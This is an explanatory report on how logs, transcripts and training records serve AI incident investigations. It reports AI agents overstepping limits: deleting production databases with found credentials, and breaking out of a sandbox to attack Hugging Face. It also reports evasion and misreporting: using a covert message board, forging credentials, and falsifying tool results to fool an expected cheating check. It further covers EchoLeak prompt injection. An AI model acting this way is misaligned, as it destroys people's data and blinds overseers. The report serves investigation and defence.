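# Append-only records of AI training and deployment as evidence in incident investigations

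## What incident records are and what an investigator needs from them

An incident record is information that people or programs write down as events occur and keep so that others can later establish what happened. For an artificial intelligence (AI) system, the record can hold the instructions the system received, the text it produced, the commands it sent to other software, and the history of how its developer trained it. A record is append-only when people and programs can add new entries but cannot change or remove existing ones. This restriction matters because the organisation that runs an AI system, its operator, usually also holds its records, and after an accident the operator has an interest in what they show.

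In April 2026 PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms, lost its live database. Its founder, Jer Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that an AI coding agent had deleted the data in nine seconds with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted it. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Its task concerned only the staging environment, a separate copy of the service for testing. When a credential failed to match, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume.

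The request that deleted the database, which both PocketOS and Railway have published, shows what happened but very little about why. The agent's decision to send it depended on the text in the model's context at that moment and on tendencies the model had acquired in training, before PocketOS used it. The token's permissions and Railway's software then determined whether the request could succeed. Explaining the deletion therefore requires records of the action, the system that acted and the training that shaped it, and in this case no single company held them all.

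In October 2026, Landymore reported that an agent had erased the final cut of a Swedish reality competition (*AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 agent-related events disclosed since 2022 and noted that general incident repositories rarely capture the mechanisms behind a failure.

### Models, agents and the traces they leave

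A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer sets these weights by training the model, first to predict text from a huge collection of documents and then to behave as an assistant. Much of the second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt is called a rollout. The developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, which can later be used to find when a behaviour appeared.

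The cause of a model's behavior can lie as far back as its training, as a small episode at OpenAI shows. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the company had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, and a feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other modes. An investigator with every customer conversation could have measured how often goblins appeared, but would have needed the training records to find the misplaced reward.

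Running a trained model is called inference. The weights stay fixed, but the output can still vary between runs because the software usually picks each piece of text partly at random. An AI agent is a model run in a loop by ordinary code, called the scaffold, which lets it pursue a goal over many steps. To take an action such as deleting a file, the model produces text requesting it, known as a tool call. The scaffold carries out the call and feeds the result back to the model as new input. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) divides the resulting log into inputs, execution and outputs, and singles out the model's written reasoning, which often shows an intention before any action does. A transcript is the stored sequence of inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results from one run. It shows what the agent requested, but an investigator also needs the log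 of the service that received the request to see what the request did.

Two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures, help protect such records. A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. An investigator who obtained the hash of a log on Monday can tell on Friday whether the log is still the same, provided that nobody could also replace the Monday hash. Hash chains and Merkle trees extend this check to logs that keep growing. The holder of a private key computes a digital signature from the data, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. A valid signature shows that someone used the private key to sign exactly these data, but not that the signer told the truth or was authorized to use the key.

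### Five properties of a record

An investigator needs a log to have five qualities, and it can have any of them without the others. People often treat these as one quality when they call a log "reliable" or "tamper-proof."

| Property | Meaning | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The entry has not changed since its writing | An engineer edits the log after the accident |
| Authenticity | The entry comes from the named source | An agent writes entries under the logging program's name |
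| Completeness | Every event that belonged in the record went in, and the investigator received it all | The agent sends a command over a channel that nobody logs |
| Truth at the time of writing | The entry was correct when made | An agent logs a test as passed that it never ran |
| Availability | The investigator can obtain and read the entry | The provider deletes the transcript after 30 days, and the investigator asks on day 40 |

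Append-only storage ensures only that entries stay as they were written, including any that were false at the time. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes, wiping data on more than 1,200 executives. AI Investigations, an open resource for people who examine such cases, adds that the agent fabricated records and wrongly claimed that the deletion was irreversible. An append-only log would have preserved the fabrications too. The site advises investigators to establish early whether the agent could write to its own record.

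Gaps in a log are worse than errors in one respect, because investigators may be able to expose a false entry using other evidence but have nothing to check when an entry is missing. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and concluded that later analysis cannot faithfully recover what the logging left out. They also warn against judging a log by its size. Existing tools tend to record operations in detail but neglect reasoning and permissions, which an investigator would ask for after an accident like the one at PocketOS.

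Whether records are available to an investigator depends mostly on how long the developer's policy is to keep them. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) noted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its rules. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep records for a default period and extend it when an investigation needs it. They also suggest a longer period from the outset for agents that, for example, handle money or have access to users' accounts.

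### Causes, and the information that tests them

The same paper offers the most developed scheme so far for deciding which records matter. The scheme borrows from the study of human factors in aviation, which traces an accident from the final mistake back through a chain of causes to the organisation behind it. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of AI agent incidents into three groups.

System factors are properties of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next: the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer adds to every session) and the scaffold. Contextual factors are specific to one occasion, such as a vague task, a tool that is broken or too powerful, or a web page containing text planted to hijack the agent (prompt injection). Cognitive errors come last in the chain, closest to the harm. The agent can miss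 an input, misread what it means, choose a bad course of action, or carry out a good one badly. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe visible flaws in behaviour and do not assume that an agent thinks as people do.

Each group of causes calls for its own evidence:

- Activity logs hold the inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component. User prompts and outside content bear on contextual factors, and logs of the scaffold on system factors. The model's reasoning and actions can bear on all three groups.
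- System documentation and access covers training methods, change logs, the exact model version and, in serious cases, access to the model itself. Documentation tests system factors, while version numbers, settings and access let an investigator reconstruct the incident.
- Tool information covers what each tool could do, which permissions it required, what errors it returned, and what state it was in before, during and after the agent used it. It tests contextual factors.

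In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o flatter its users. The company hypothesized that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to produce the effect. An investigator can't test a hypothesis like that without a change log that lists what changed and when.

Ezell and colleagues apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. From public information, they could identify a likely factor in each group: a filter that missed the attack, a malicious email in the inbox, and a model that followed the email's instructions. They could not determine whether the model had misidentified the hidden text as a user request or had identified it as foreign and followed it anyway. These two explanations require different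 fixes, and investigators would need the model's reasoning trace to tell which is correct. Microsoft's public advisory did not include that trace.

AI Investigations objects that the scheme leaves out cases in which an agent pursues its own goal, and that it gives no procedure for weighing competing hypotheses. The first objection is a little too strong, since Ezell and colleagues count an agent's manipulation of its user as a cognitive failure. But their scheme gives little help to an investigator who suspects that the agent was hiding something, and they concede that an agent's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, adds the operator's decisions to the list of causes. At PocketOS these would include the decisions to store the token in a file and to let the agent read that file.

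### The PocketOS deletion worked through

Applied to the deleted database, the scheme yields at least seven hypotheses. Several could be true together.

| Hypothesis | Kind of cause | Record that would decide |
|---|---|---|
| The agent took the volume to belong to staging only | Cognitive | Reasoning and tool results from before the request |
| The agent had evidence that the volume held live data and went ahead | Cognitive | The same, with every file and reply that the model had received |
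| The safety rules did not cover the action, or had dropped out of the model's input | System | The complete model input at the moment of the request |
| Cursor's protection against destructive commands failed | System | That component's log and version |
| Planted text told the agent to delete the volume | Contextual | All outside content that the agent had read |
| The token had more power than its owner knew | Contextual | Railway's record of the token's creation, and the screen its owner saw |
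| Training had made the model prone to use credentials it finds | System | Scored rollouts and earlier checkpoints |

Crane thought he already had the answer because he had asked the agent. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had checked nothing, and had broken every rule it had. This supports the top row of the table only weakly, because the model wrote the explanation after the event, in reply to an angry customer, and we would expect it to give a plausible story whether or not the story was true. AI Investigations classes such statements as "artifacts, not testimony", and its guide to the first hours after an incident advises against asking the agent for its reasons too early. The reasoning the model wrote before the request would be much better evidence.

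The reply does contain one useful lead. The rule that the agent quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. The agent deleted the volume through Railway's web interface, which that rule did not cover. Crane described his project as having explicit safety rules, and perhaps another rule did cover it. An investigator would need the exact text that reached the model to find out.

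The two companies disagree about the token. Crane wrote that he had created it to manage web domains, that Railway gave no warning of its wider powers, and that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied for Railway that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the broadest access available. He granted that the process did not make the choice obvious. A log entry from the day the token was created, and a copy of the token-creation page as it looked then, would resolve most of this disagreement.

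They also disagreed about the backups. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane believed that the recent backups had been deleted with the volume, and PocketOS was running on a three-month-old copy. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, and Railway kept separate disaster copies elsewhere. Tom's Hardware later confirmed that the data had been recovered. Anyone who copied what the screen showed into an incident report that weekend would have recorded false information in good faith, because the screen itself was wrong.

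There is unusually good public evidence both for and against the training hypothesis. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published two months before the deletion, describes a case from internal use that closely resembles the PocketOS incident. The model lacked the login it needed for GitHub, a site for sharing code. Instead of asking, it searched for and used a misplaced token that it knew belonged to someone else. Yet in more than a hundred test scenarios, Anthropic also found the model more careful than its predecessor about destructive actions, including deleting data volumes. So the theft of the token fits the model's known habits better than the deletion does. Anthropic had another model summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts and found over-eager behaviour among the most common concerns, but an outsider would need the rollouts and their scores to tell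 whether training had rewarded such behaviour.

Even a full set of logs might fit two or three explanations. Wang and colleagues point out that a trace can contain a plausible cause without showing that the outcome depended on it. A stronger test is to change the suspected factor and run the agent again. An investigator could give the same model version the same input, with a harmless imitation of Railway's service in place of the real one, and then reword the git rule or label the volume as live data. Because the model's output varies, the investigator would have to run each version many times and compare the rates, such as deletion in 14 of 50 runs with the original rule and 2 of 50 with the new one (the figures are invented). To set up the test, the investigator needs the exact version and settings of the model, its complete input, and the state of every tool at the moment the agent acted.

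## How records were used in the July 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to attack a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, but it gave them a shared store of software packages called Artifactory, and they found ways to use it as a message board and as a route to the internet. Many of them had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July. They ran commands on 41 of the company's production workers, the programs that process users' datasets, and downloaded four private code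 repositories. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, and it disclosed the incident the next day.

OpenAI and a group of outside investigators each published a report on the incident on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the length of OpenAI's technical report as 37 pages and that of the outside report as 91. The outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), sets out what the investigators learned in six days on OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests how dangerous AI systems could be, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research,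 which worked with METR on the inquiry. They describe the gaps in their evidence at length, so readers can see what each record let them establish and what it did not.

### Preserving the evidence and linking two inquiries

OpenAI began preserving evidence before it knew there had been an attack. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked Artifactory out of service. Responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken administrator control, so on 5 July they took the system offline and preserved its storage. A fresh installation replaced it on 6 July, and cybersecurity tests resumed the next day. The new installation started with an empty message board. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the change, dated 26 June, in which an agent was already reading other agents' messages. For the ten days between that transcript and the change, they had to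 rely on OpenAI's assurance that they were not missing any critical step.

A monitoring tool had also raised an alert earlier, on 27 June. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Staff had therefore read the necessary log entry two weeks before the break-in, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not learn of its significance.

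Responders began a second round of preservation after an alert on 19 July about unusual activity around Artifactory's accounts. They saved the files that agents had left in an outside storage account on a service OpenAI calls Organization 1. They also wiped and rebuilt the machines the agents had taken over. Wiping a machine destroys any evidence on its disk that has not been copied, and OpenAI does not say whether anyone copied the disks first.

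The saved files connected the two companies' investigations. Hugging Face had announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day only as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had accessed its data. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files from the storage account and told Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and that its investigation had also found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory system and the same storage account.

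The credentials were the weakest of these matches. Agents had found some Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where a second intruder could also have found them, and OpenAI concluded from the match only that the two incidents might be the same. The hostname is much harder to explain as a coincidence because it belonged to an internal OpenAI system. All three matches are stronger evidence because each company had collected its records before it knew what the other held. A false match would have required corresponding errors or false entries in both companies' logs.

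OpenAI is the source for this exchange, but Wijk and colleagues found a smaller match of the same kind. Hugging Face reported cutting off the intruders on 13 July, and agents in the transcripts discover at about that time that their credentials no longer work.

### Collecting transcripts and testing their coverage

The investigators used two sources of evidence, the message board and the agents' transcripts. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, as part of a section of Artifactory that held about 20 million files and directories. About 1.2 million of these began with the two letters that agents used to mark their messages. Most were fragments of larger files, and after reassembling them the investigators had over 70,000 distinct messages and files. The investigators and an OpenAI researcher also examined the remaining 18.8 million entries, which did not look like deliberate communication.

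During the first visit, at the end of July, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. It had chosen these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the known steps of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. Such a search tends to find what the searcher already knows about, and no one could tell from the transcripts alone how many others were missing.

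When an agent posted a message, the message appeared on the board and the action of posting it appeared in the agent's transcript. The investigators therefore drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had posted each one. Fifteen messages in this first sample concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of them to an agent. A more detailed search by OpenAI traced six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack, traced a quarter of them, and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of agent activity.

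This result led to a broader collection of transcripts. METR had proposed one on 3 August, but OpenAI had preferred to continue with the existing collection because a complete set would take substantial time to assemble. After METR stated in its next draft that its transcripts held only a minority of the activity, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts. These covered every ExploitGym run by the two models between 7 and 13 July whose transcript contained the board's address and the marker for messages. With the earlier set, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts.

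When the investigators ran the test again, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had posted them and six more to an agent, leaving one without an author. From this they estimate that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. The sample is small, and by a standard calculation 93 successes are compatible with a true share between about 86% and 97%, but the difference between 30% and 90% is far too large to be chance.

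Part of the shortfall came from transcripts that ended early. One agent sent a message three and a half hours after its transcript ended. Another part came from resets, which returned an agent's container (the isolated computer environment it works in) and its memory to an earlier state. Resets also removed the latest part of the agent's transcript, so the transcripts were not append-only. The agent's messages on the illicit message board survived, which made the board a better record than the official transcripts in this respect. One agent wrote in its reasoning about seeing messages of its own that it did not remember sending. Using a separate method, Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets removed 3–4% of the agents' activity after they had found the board from the transcripts.

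The coverage test starts from messages on the main board, so it cannot detect conversations that took place elsewhere or messages deleted before the copy was made. Agents did communicate in other parts of Artifactory and through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through Artifactory. The investigators thought this estimate was plausible but did not check it carefully.

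Agents sometimes tried to edit or delete messages on the board, and the investigators saw none of these attempts succeed. However, OpenAI copied the board after agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues worry mainly about changes on 19 July, the day before the copy. But according to the timeline in OpenAI's report, agents forged administrator credentials on 13 July, so changes could have been made throughout the week before the copy, and the investigators had no transcripts from the later days. They judge it unlikely that anyone materially altered the board, because the attempts they saw had failed and agents had little reason to make more. That judgement is sensible, but comparing the board with an earlier copy would have given much stronger evidence.

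Anyone could post on the board under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents responded by signing their messages cryptographically, and 19 of them had posted public keys by the end of that day. At first the investigators did not know whether a name referred to the same agent throughout. With the fuller set of transcripts, they could trace almost any message to its author's transcript, and they became confident that a name usually did refer to one agent.

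### Rebuilding the timeline

The transcripts included approximate start and end times for each run but no times for the actions in between. Because some runs lasted for days, the order of events across agents was largely unknown. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available.

The investigators looked for moments when an agent learned the time, for example by running a command that prints the date or by receiving a web page with a fresh timestamp. Often the agent could do this only because it had reached the internet against OpenAI's intentions. The investigators then spaced the steps between two such moments evenly to estimate when each one happened. If an agent saw the time at 10:00 and again at 10:30 and took 60 steps in between, the twentieth step would fall at 10:10. The method assumes that every step takes equally long, which is false,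 but the error is small when the known times are close together.

To measure the error, the investigators hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates fell within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. This test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to cluster and the hidden one usually had a close neighbour. OpenAI therefore looked up the exact times of 20 actions as an outside check. The ten times that the investigators had taken from the transcript were right to within seconds, and the ten they had interpolated were right to within a few minutes.

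OpenAI's own timeline permits a further comparison, since the investigators did not see that report before it came out.

| Event (times in UTC) | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First message on the main board, 8 July | about 23:00 | 16:01 |
| Discovery of working Hugging Face credentials, 10 July | about 09:40 | 09:41 |
| First internal data from a Hugging Face server, 11 July | about 04:40 | 04:38 |
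| First command on a Hugging Face server, 11 July | about 16:00 | 16:07 |

The two reports agree closely in the last three rows, but they are not fully independent, because Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the attack from timelines that OpenAI and Hugging Face had already made available. The seven-hour gap in the top row is probably there because the reports count different events. According to the investigators, the agent that founded the board discovered that it could create directories in Artifactory about seven hours before it used one to ask for help, and it made several as tests in the meantime. That puts the discovery at about 16:00, so OpenAI's 16:01 entry may well be one of the tests. Investigators can tell from a server log when an agent created a directory, but they need the agent's reasoning to tell whether it was already trying to talk to anyone.

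The reports also differ on what the agent found on 10 July. OpenAI counts 14 valid credentials in a public dataset, while the investigators mention two, and neither report explains the difference.

Timing errors of hours matter most when investigators are trying to work out who learned a technique from whom. One act of tampering seemed to have happened before the message board existed, which would have changed the account of how the technique spread. The investigators concluded that the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was badly wrong, or the event was not tampering. If every entry had had a timestamp, they would not have had to estimate when the event happened.

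### Tool results that were false when written

At least 96 of the transcripts, over 7%, contain tool calls that agents had falsified. Each falsified call shows a command that did not run as written or a result that the command did not produce. In one case, a command that should have printed one word returned another. The agents' written reasoning shows that they did this because they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to search their transcripts for signs that they had obtained the flag by cheating. OpenAI had not switched on any such check.

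All the falsified calls the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the preparations for them were visible earlier in the same transcripts. The investigators looked for subtler cases and found none, but they concede that a more skilful falsification would be designed to be harder to detect. Their count of 96 is probably too low. An early search for deception missed all the falsified calls, and the later search that found the 96 missed some known examples, including one by the agent that founded the board.

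Agents had less success altering entries that already existed. Many edited or deleted log files inside their own containers, but this did not affect the transcripts, which a separate mechanism wrote. Wijk and colleagues found no case up to 13 July in which an agent changed an earlier transcript entry, though they cannot rule it out. Keeping the recorder separate from the agent helped, but it protected only entries already stored, because the recorder still relied on the agent's environment to report what each command had done.

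OpenAI's report says that none of the manipulation attempts the company observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". But the investigators write that agents altered outputs in the actual transcripts the investigation received. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report when they wrote this, and checking its claims was outside their remit. It is unclear whether the two accounts refer to the same logs.

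OpenAI's grader for ExploitGym did not read transcripts, so the statement is true of the grader but tells us little. Wijk and colleagues guess that if OpenAI had used a model to judge how agents obtained their flags, that model would have read transcripts like the ones Wijk's team received. If the monitors also read such transcripts, the two statements seem to contradict each other.

OpenAI's statement and the investigators' finding could still both be true, depending on what "affected" means. As far as anyone has found, no agent altered an entry after the recorder had stored it. The recorder correctly stored a result that was already untrue (false at source), which a hash chain would not have prevented. On this reading, OpenAI's claim is about whether entries were changed after they were stored, and the investigators' claim is about whether they were true when written. OpenAI's statement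 would then be much less reassuring than it sounds, because a monitor that reads a false result may still draw the wrong conclusion. OpenAI could settle the matter by saying which log its monitors read and which component writes it.

Investigators can detect a false result by checking the log of the service that received the request, but commands that ran only inside an agent's container left no such record outside it. The test that returned the wrong word ran only inside the container.

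### Reading transcripts that no person could finish

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The three investigators could not have read them all in six days, or even six months, so they gave most of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents searched the whole set twelve times for particular kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators estimate that this used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI supplied for free.

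The investigators call these analysts "often unreliable". One analyst left out a large amount of data when it prepared a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. More subtly, the analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, under a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too serious, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

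GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack that it helped analyze. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the effort a "slop-vestigation" and concluded that there are not yet good methods for understanding large groups of agents.

The agents' reasoning suggests that most of those studied were mainly interested in how the scorer worked, which the record of their actions alone could not have shown. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. The agents did download private test data, which fits that account, but most of them had concluded that their tasks were impossible and already knew how to compute the flags. Wijk and colleagues had their analysts classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in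 its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in how the scorer worked, and 89 hoped to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. When the analysts had to pick a single main motive, they chose interest in the scorer for about 60% of the agents and the hope of finding solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

These percentages are uncertain because the investigators had no time to inspect the classifications closely and the two motives often overlapped. The distinction still matters for preventing a repeat, because keeping answers off the internet would remove the motive that OpenAI stresses but would do little to stop agents that attack a company to learn how a grader works.

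### Testing the cause without the model

The investigators could not take the obvious next step, a replay like the one proposed for the PocketOS case, because OpenAI had shut the model down, encrypted it and restricted access to it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. OpenAI had good security reasons for these restrictions, since the model had just broken into another company, but they meant that nobody could examine the preserved model as evidence.

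The software faults were easier to test. OpenAI reported the weaknesses in Artifactory to its maker, JFrog, and the two companies reproduced them together and checked that the fixes worked. A flaw in ordinary software usually behaves the same way each time, and anyone with the right version can trigger it. An agent's decision to exploit the flaw is much harder to reproduce, and in this case it depended on a model that was no longer accessible.

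One hypothesis was that impossible tasks had driven the agents to cheat, and it could be tested only through comparisons within the existing records. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This does not establish that impossibility was the cause, because agents with unsolvable tasks also keep working for longer, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board. The impossibility of the task and the length of the run could each have contributed.

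After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise systems outside its task. It used the test to compare the simple instructions it uses in research with the instructions and software of its commercial products. In preliminary results, the rate was more than 100 times lower with the commercial setup. This is good evidence that the setup affects the behavior of whichever model OpenAI tested. It does not show that the research model would have behaved the same way, or how that model acquired the tendency.

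### The terms of access and the dispute over independence

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on the terms of the inquiry on 29 July. The investigators would cover the period from 26 June to 13 July and answer seven questions, about the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and the influence of the test. They would not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The terms also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response, and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

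OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty snippets, compared with over a hundred in the investigators' private version, and as a result many passages appear only in paraphrase. It also commented on several drafts. In return, the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work and print a statement at the top on whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description. They stated that no redaction affected their conclusions except where noted in the text. METR took no payment apart from the computing credit.

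Readers on the forum LessWrong objected to much of this in comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. One called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow, and thought it unacceptable to rely on a model that had taken part in the misbehaviour, at least if models might be conspiring. Another argued that a report is not independent if its subject can redact it and can decline to invite the investigators next time. That reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, by law if necessary. A third thought the team should have withdrawn once it learned that agents had started coordinating before the period it could study in detail. Others replied that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back when their data proved inadequate, and that the report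 states its limits openly.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They nevertheless stand by their conclusions on the questions they were asked. They think OpenAI was forthcoming and that bringing in outside researchers during an investigation is valuable.

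This candid admission supports the critics' main point that the investigators' independence depended on OpenAI's goodwill. But the report is still useful. Its most reliable findings are those that OpenAI could not easily have steered, such as the coverage test, in which the investigators drew a sample from one record and checked it against another. When OpenAI repeated that test, the results made its first selection of transcripts look worse than the company might have liked. The report is weakest where the investigators had to rely on OpenAI's statements, for example about the days before 7 July. It also does not address the questions that the terms ruled out, including why the model was disposed to act as it did, which is the most important question for prevention.

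METR had already described what an answer to that question would take. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal, which METR published on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. A root-cause investigation, on this view, should establish whether particular reinforcement learning runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. Its list of requirements can be set against what the investigators had in August:

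| What METR asks for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts with a bit over 90% of the activity on the main board, and a single transcript from before 6 July |
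| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data, for example to count similar incidents | None, since training was out of scope |
| Ablation, which means removing part of the training data to see how the behaviour changes (desirable for the most thorough inquiries) | None |

Only the developer holds the records needed for the bottom two rows. OpenAI has since searched its past training rollouts for the origins of the behaviour and reports that similar behaviour increased during training, but no outside investigator has published a check of that work.

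## What to record during training

To explain why OpenAI's research model behaved as it did in July, investigators would need records made during its training. Developers often have to make such records months before anyone knows which behaviour will matter. A useful standard is that the records let a competent outsider repeat any stretch of the training with one thing changed and see whether the behaviour still appears. Eight kinds of record serve that purpose.

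| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Data versions and order | What had the model seen, and what did it see just before the behaviour appeared? |
| Code and configuration | Which program and settings produced each update to the weights? |
| Random seeds | Which of the many possible random choices did the software make? |
| Reward functions and graders | What did training reward, and did the scoring change before the behaviour did? |
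| Reinforcement-learning environments and rollouts | What did the model try, with which tools, and what score did it get? |
| Checkpoints | When did the behaviour first appear? |
| Evaluation results | What had the developer tested, and what did it know at the time? |
| Human decisions and their reasons | Who approved a change, on what evidence, and over whose objections? |

The order of training data is easy to overlook but worth recording. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, found that language models predict their training text better than text they have never seen, and that this advantage was greatest at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on a passage, then faded. If a behaviour appears between two checkpoints, the data used between them is therefore the first place to look, and investigators can't identify that data from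 an unordered list of datasets.

A random seed is the number from which software generates its "random" choices, such as the model's initial weights and the order of the training data. These choices strongly affect the final weights. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, trained a small image-recognition network many times, changing only the seed. The final sets of weights were about 71 units apart on average, although each was only about 55 units from zero.

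Even with the same seed, a second training run may not reproduce the first exactly. Computers round the results of additions, so the order can change the total. In a common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the computer works from left to right and to 1 if it does the subtraction first. *Hawkeye* (2026) identifies the way specialised hardware adds long sums as a main source of such differences. They can arise between two chips or even on the same chip. The configuration record should therefore include the hardware, the software libraries and the number format.

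Records of reinforcement learning need the most detail. If the grader that scores an attempt is a language model, its version and instructions affect the score. The environment is the simulated computer or service in which the model works. A record of it has to include the tools and network access the model actually had, because a broken connection can make an ordinary task impossible even when the task description is unchanged.

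### What an experiment tracker captures

Many developers already record part of this with an experiment tracker, a program for comparing training runs. MLflow, which is open source, and Weights & Biases, a commercial service, work in much the same way. For one fine-tuning run (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset), the steps are roughly these:

1. The training script calls the tracker, which opens a run with an identifier, a start time and a user name. If the code is in a git repository, the tracker can also note its current version.
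2. The script sends its settings, such as the seed and the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights.
3. The script names the dataset, usually by its address and sometimes with a hash.
4. During training, the script sends measurements with step numbers, for example the model's prediction error every ten steps.
5. The script uploads checkpoints and other files, or records where it has put them.
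6. When the script ends, the tracker marks the run as finished or failed. Members of the team can then add notes and compare it with other runs.

Experiment trackers work well for choosing a learning rate, but their records are weak evidence. A tracker receives only what the training script sends, and a team can train a model without one. Users can also change or delete records later. MLflow lets them overwrite a run's tags or delete the run, and Weights & Biases lets them change the recorded settings of a finished run. The entry for a dataset may be only the file's address, and someone may later move or overwrite that file.

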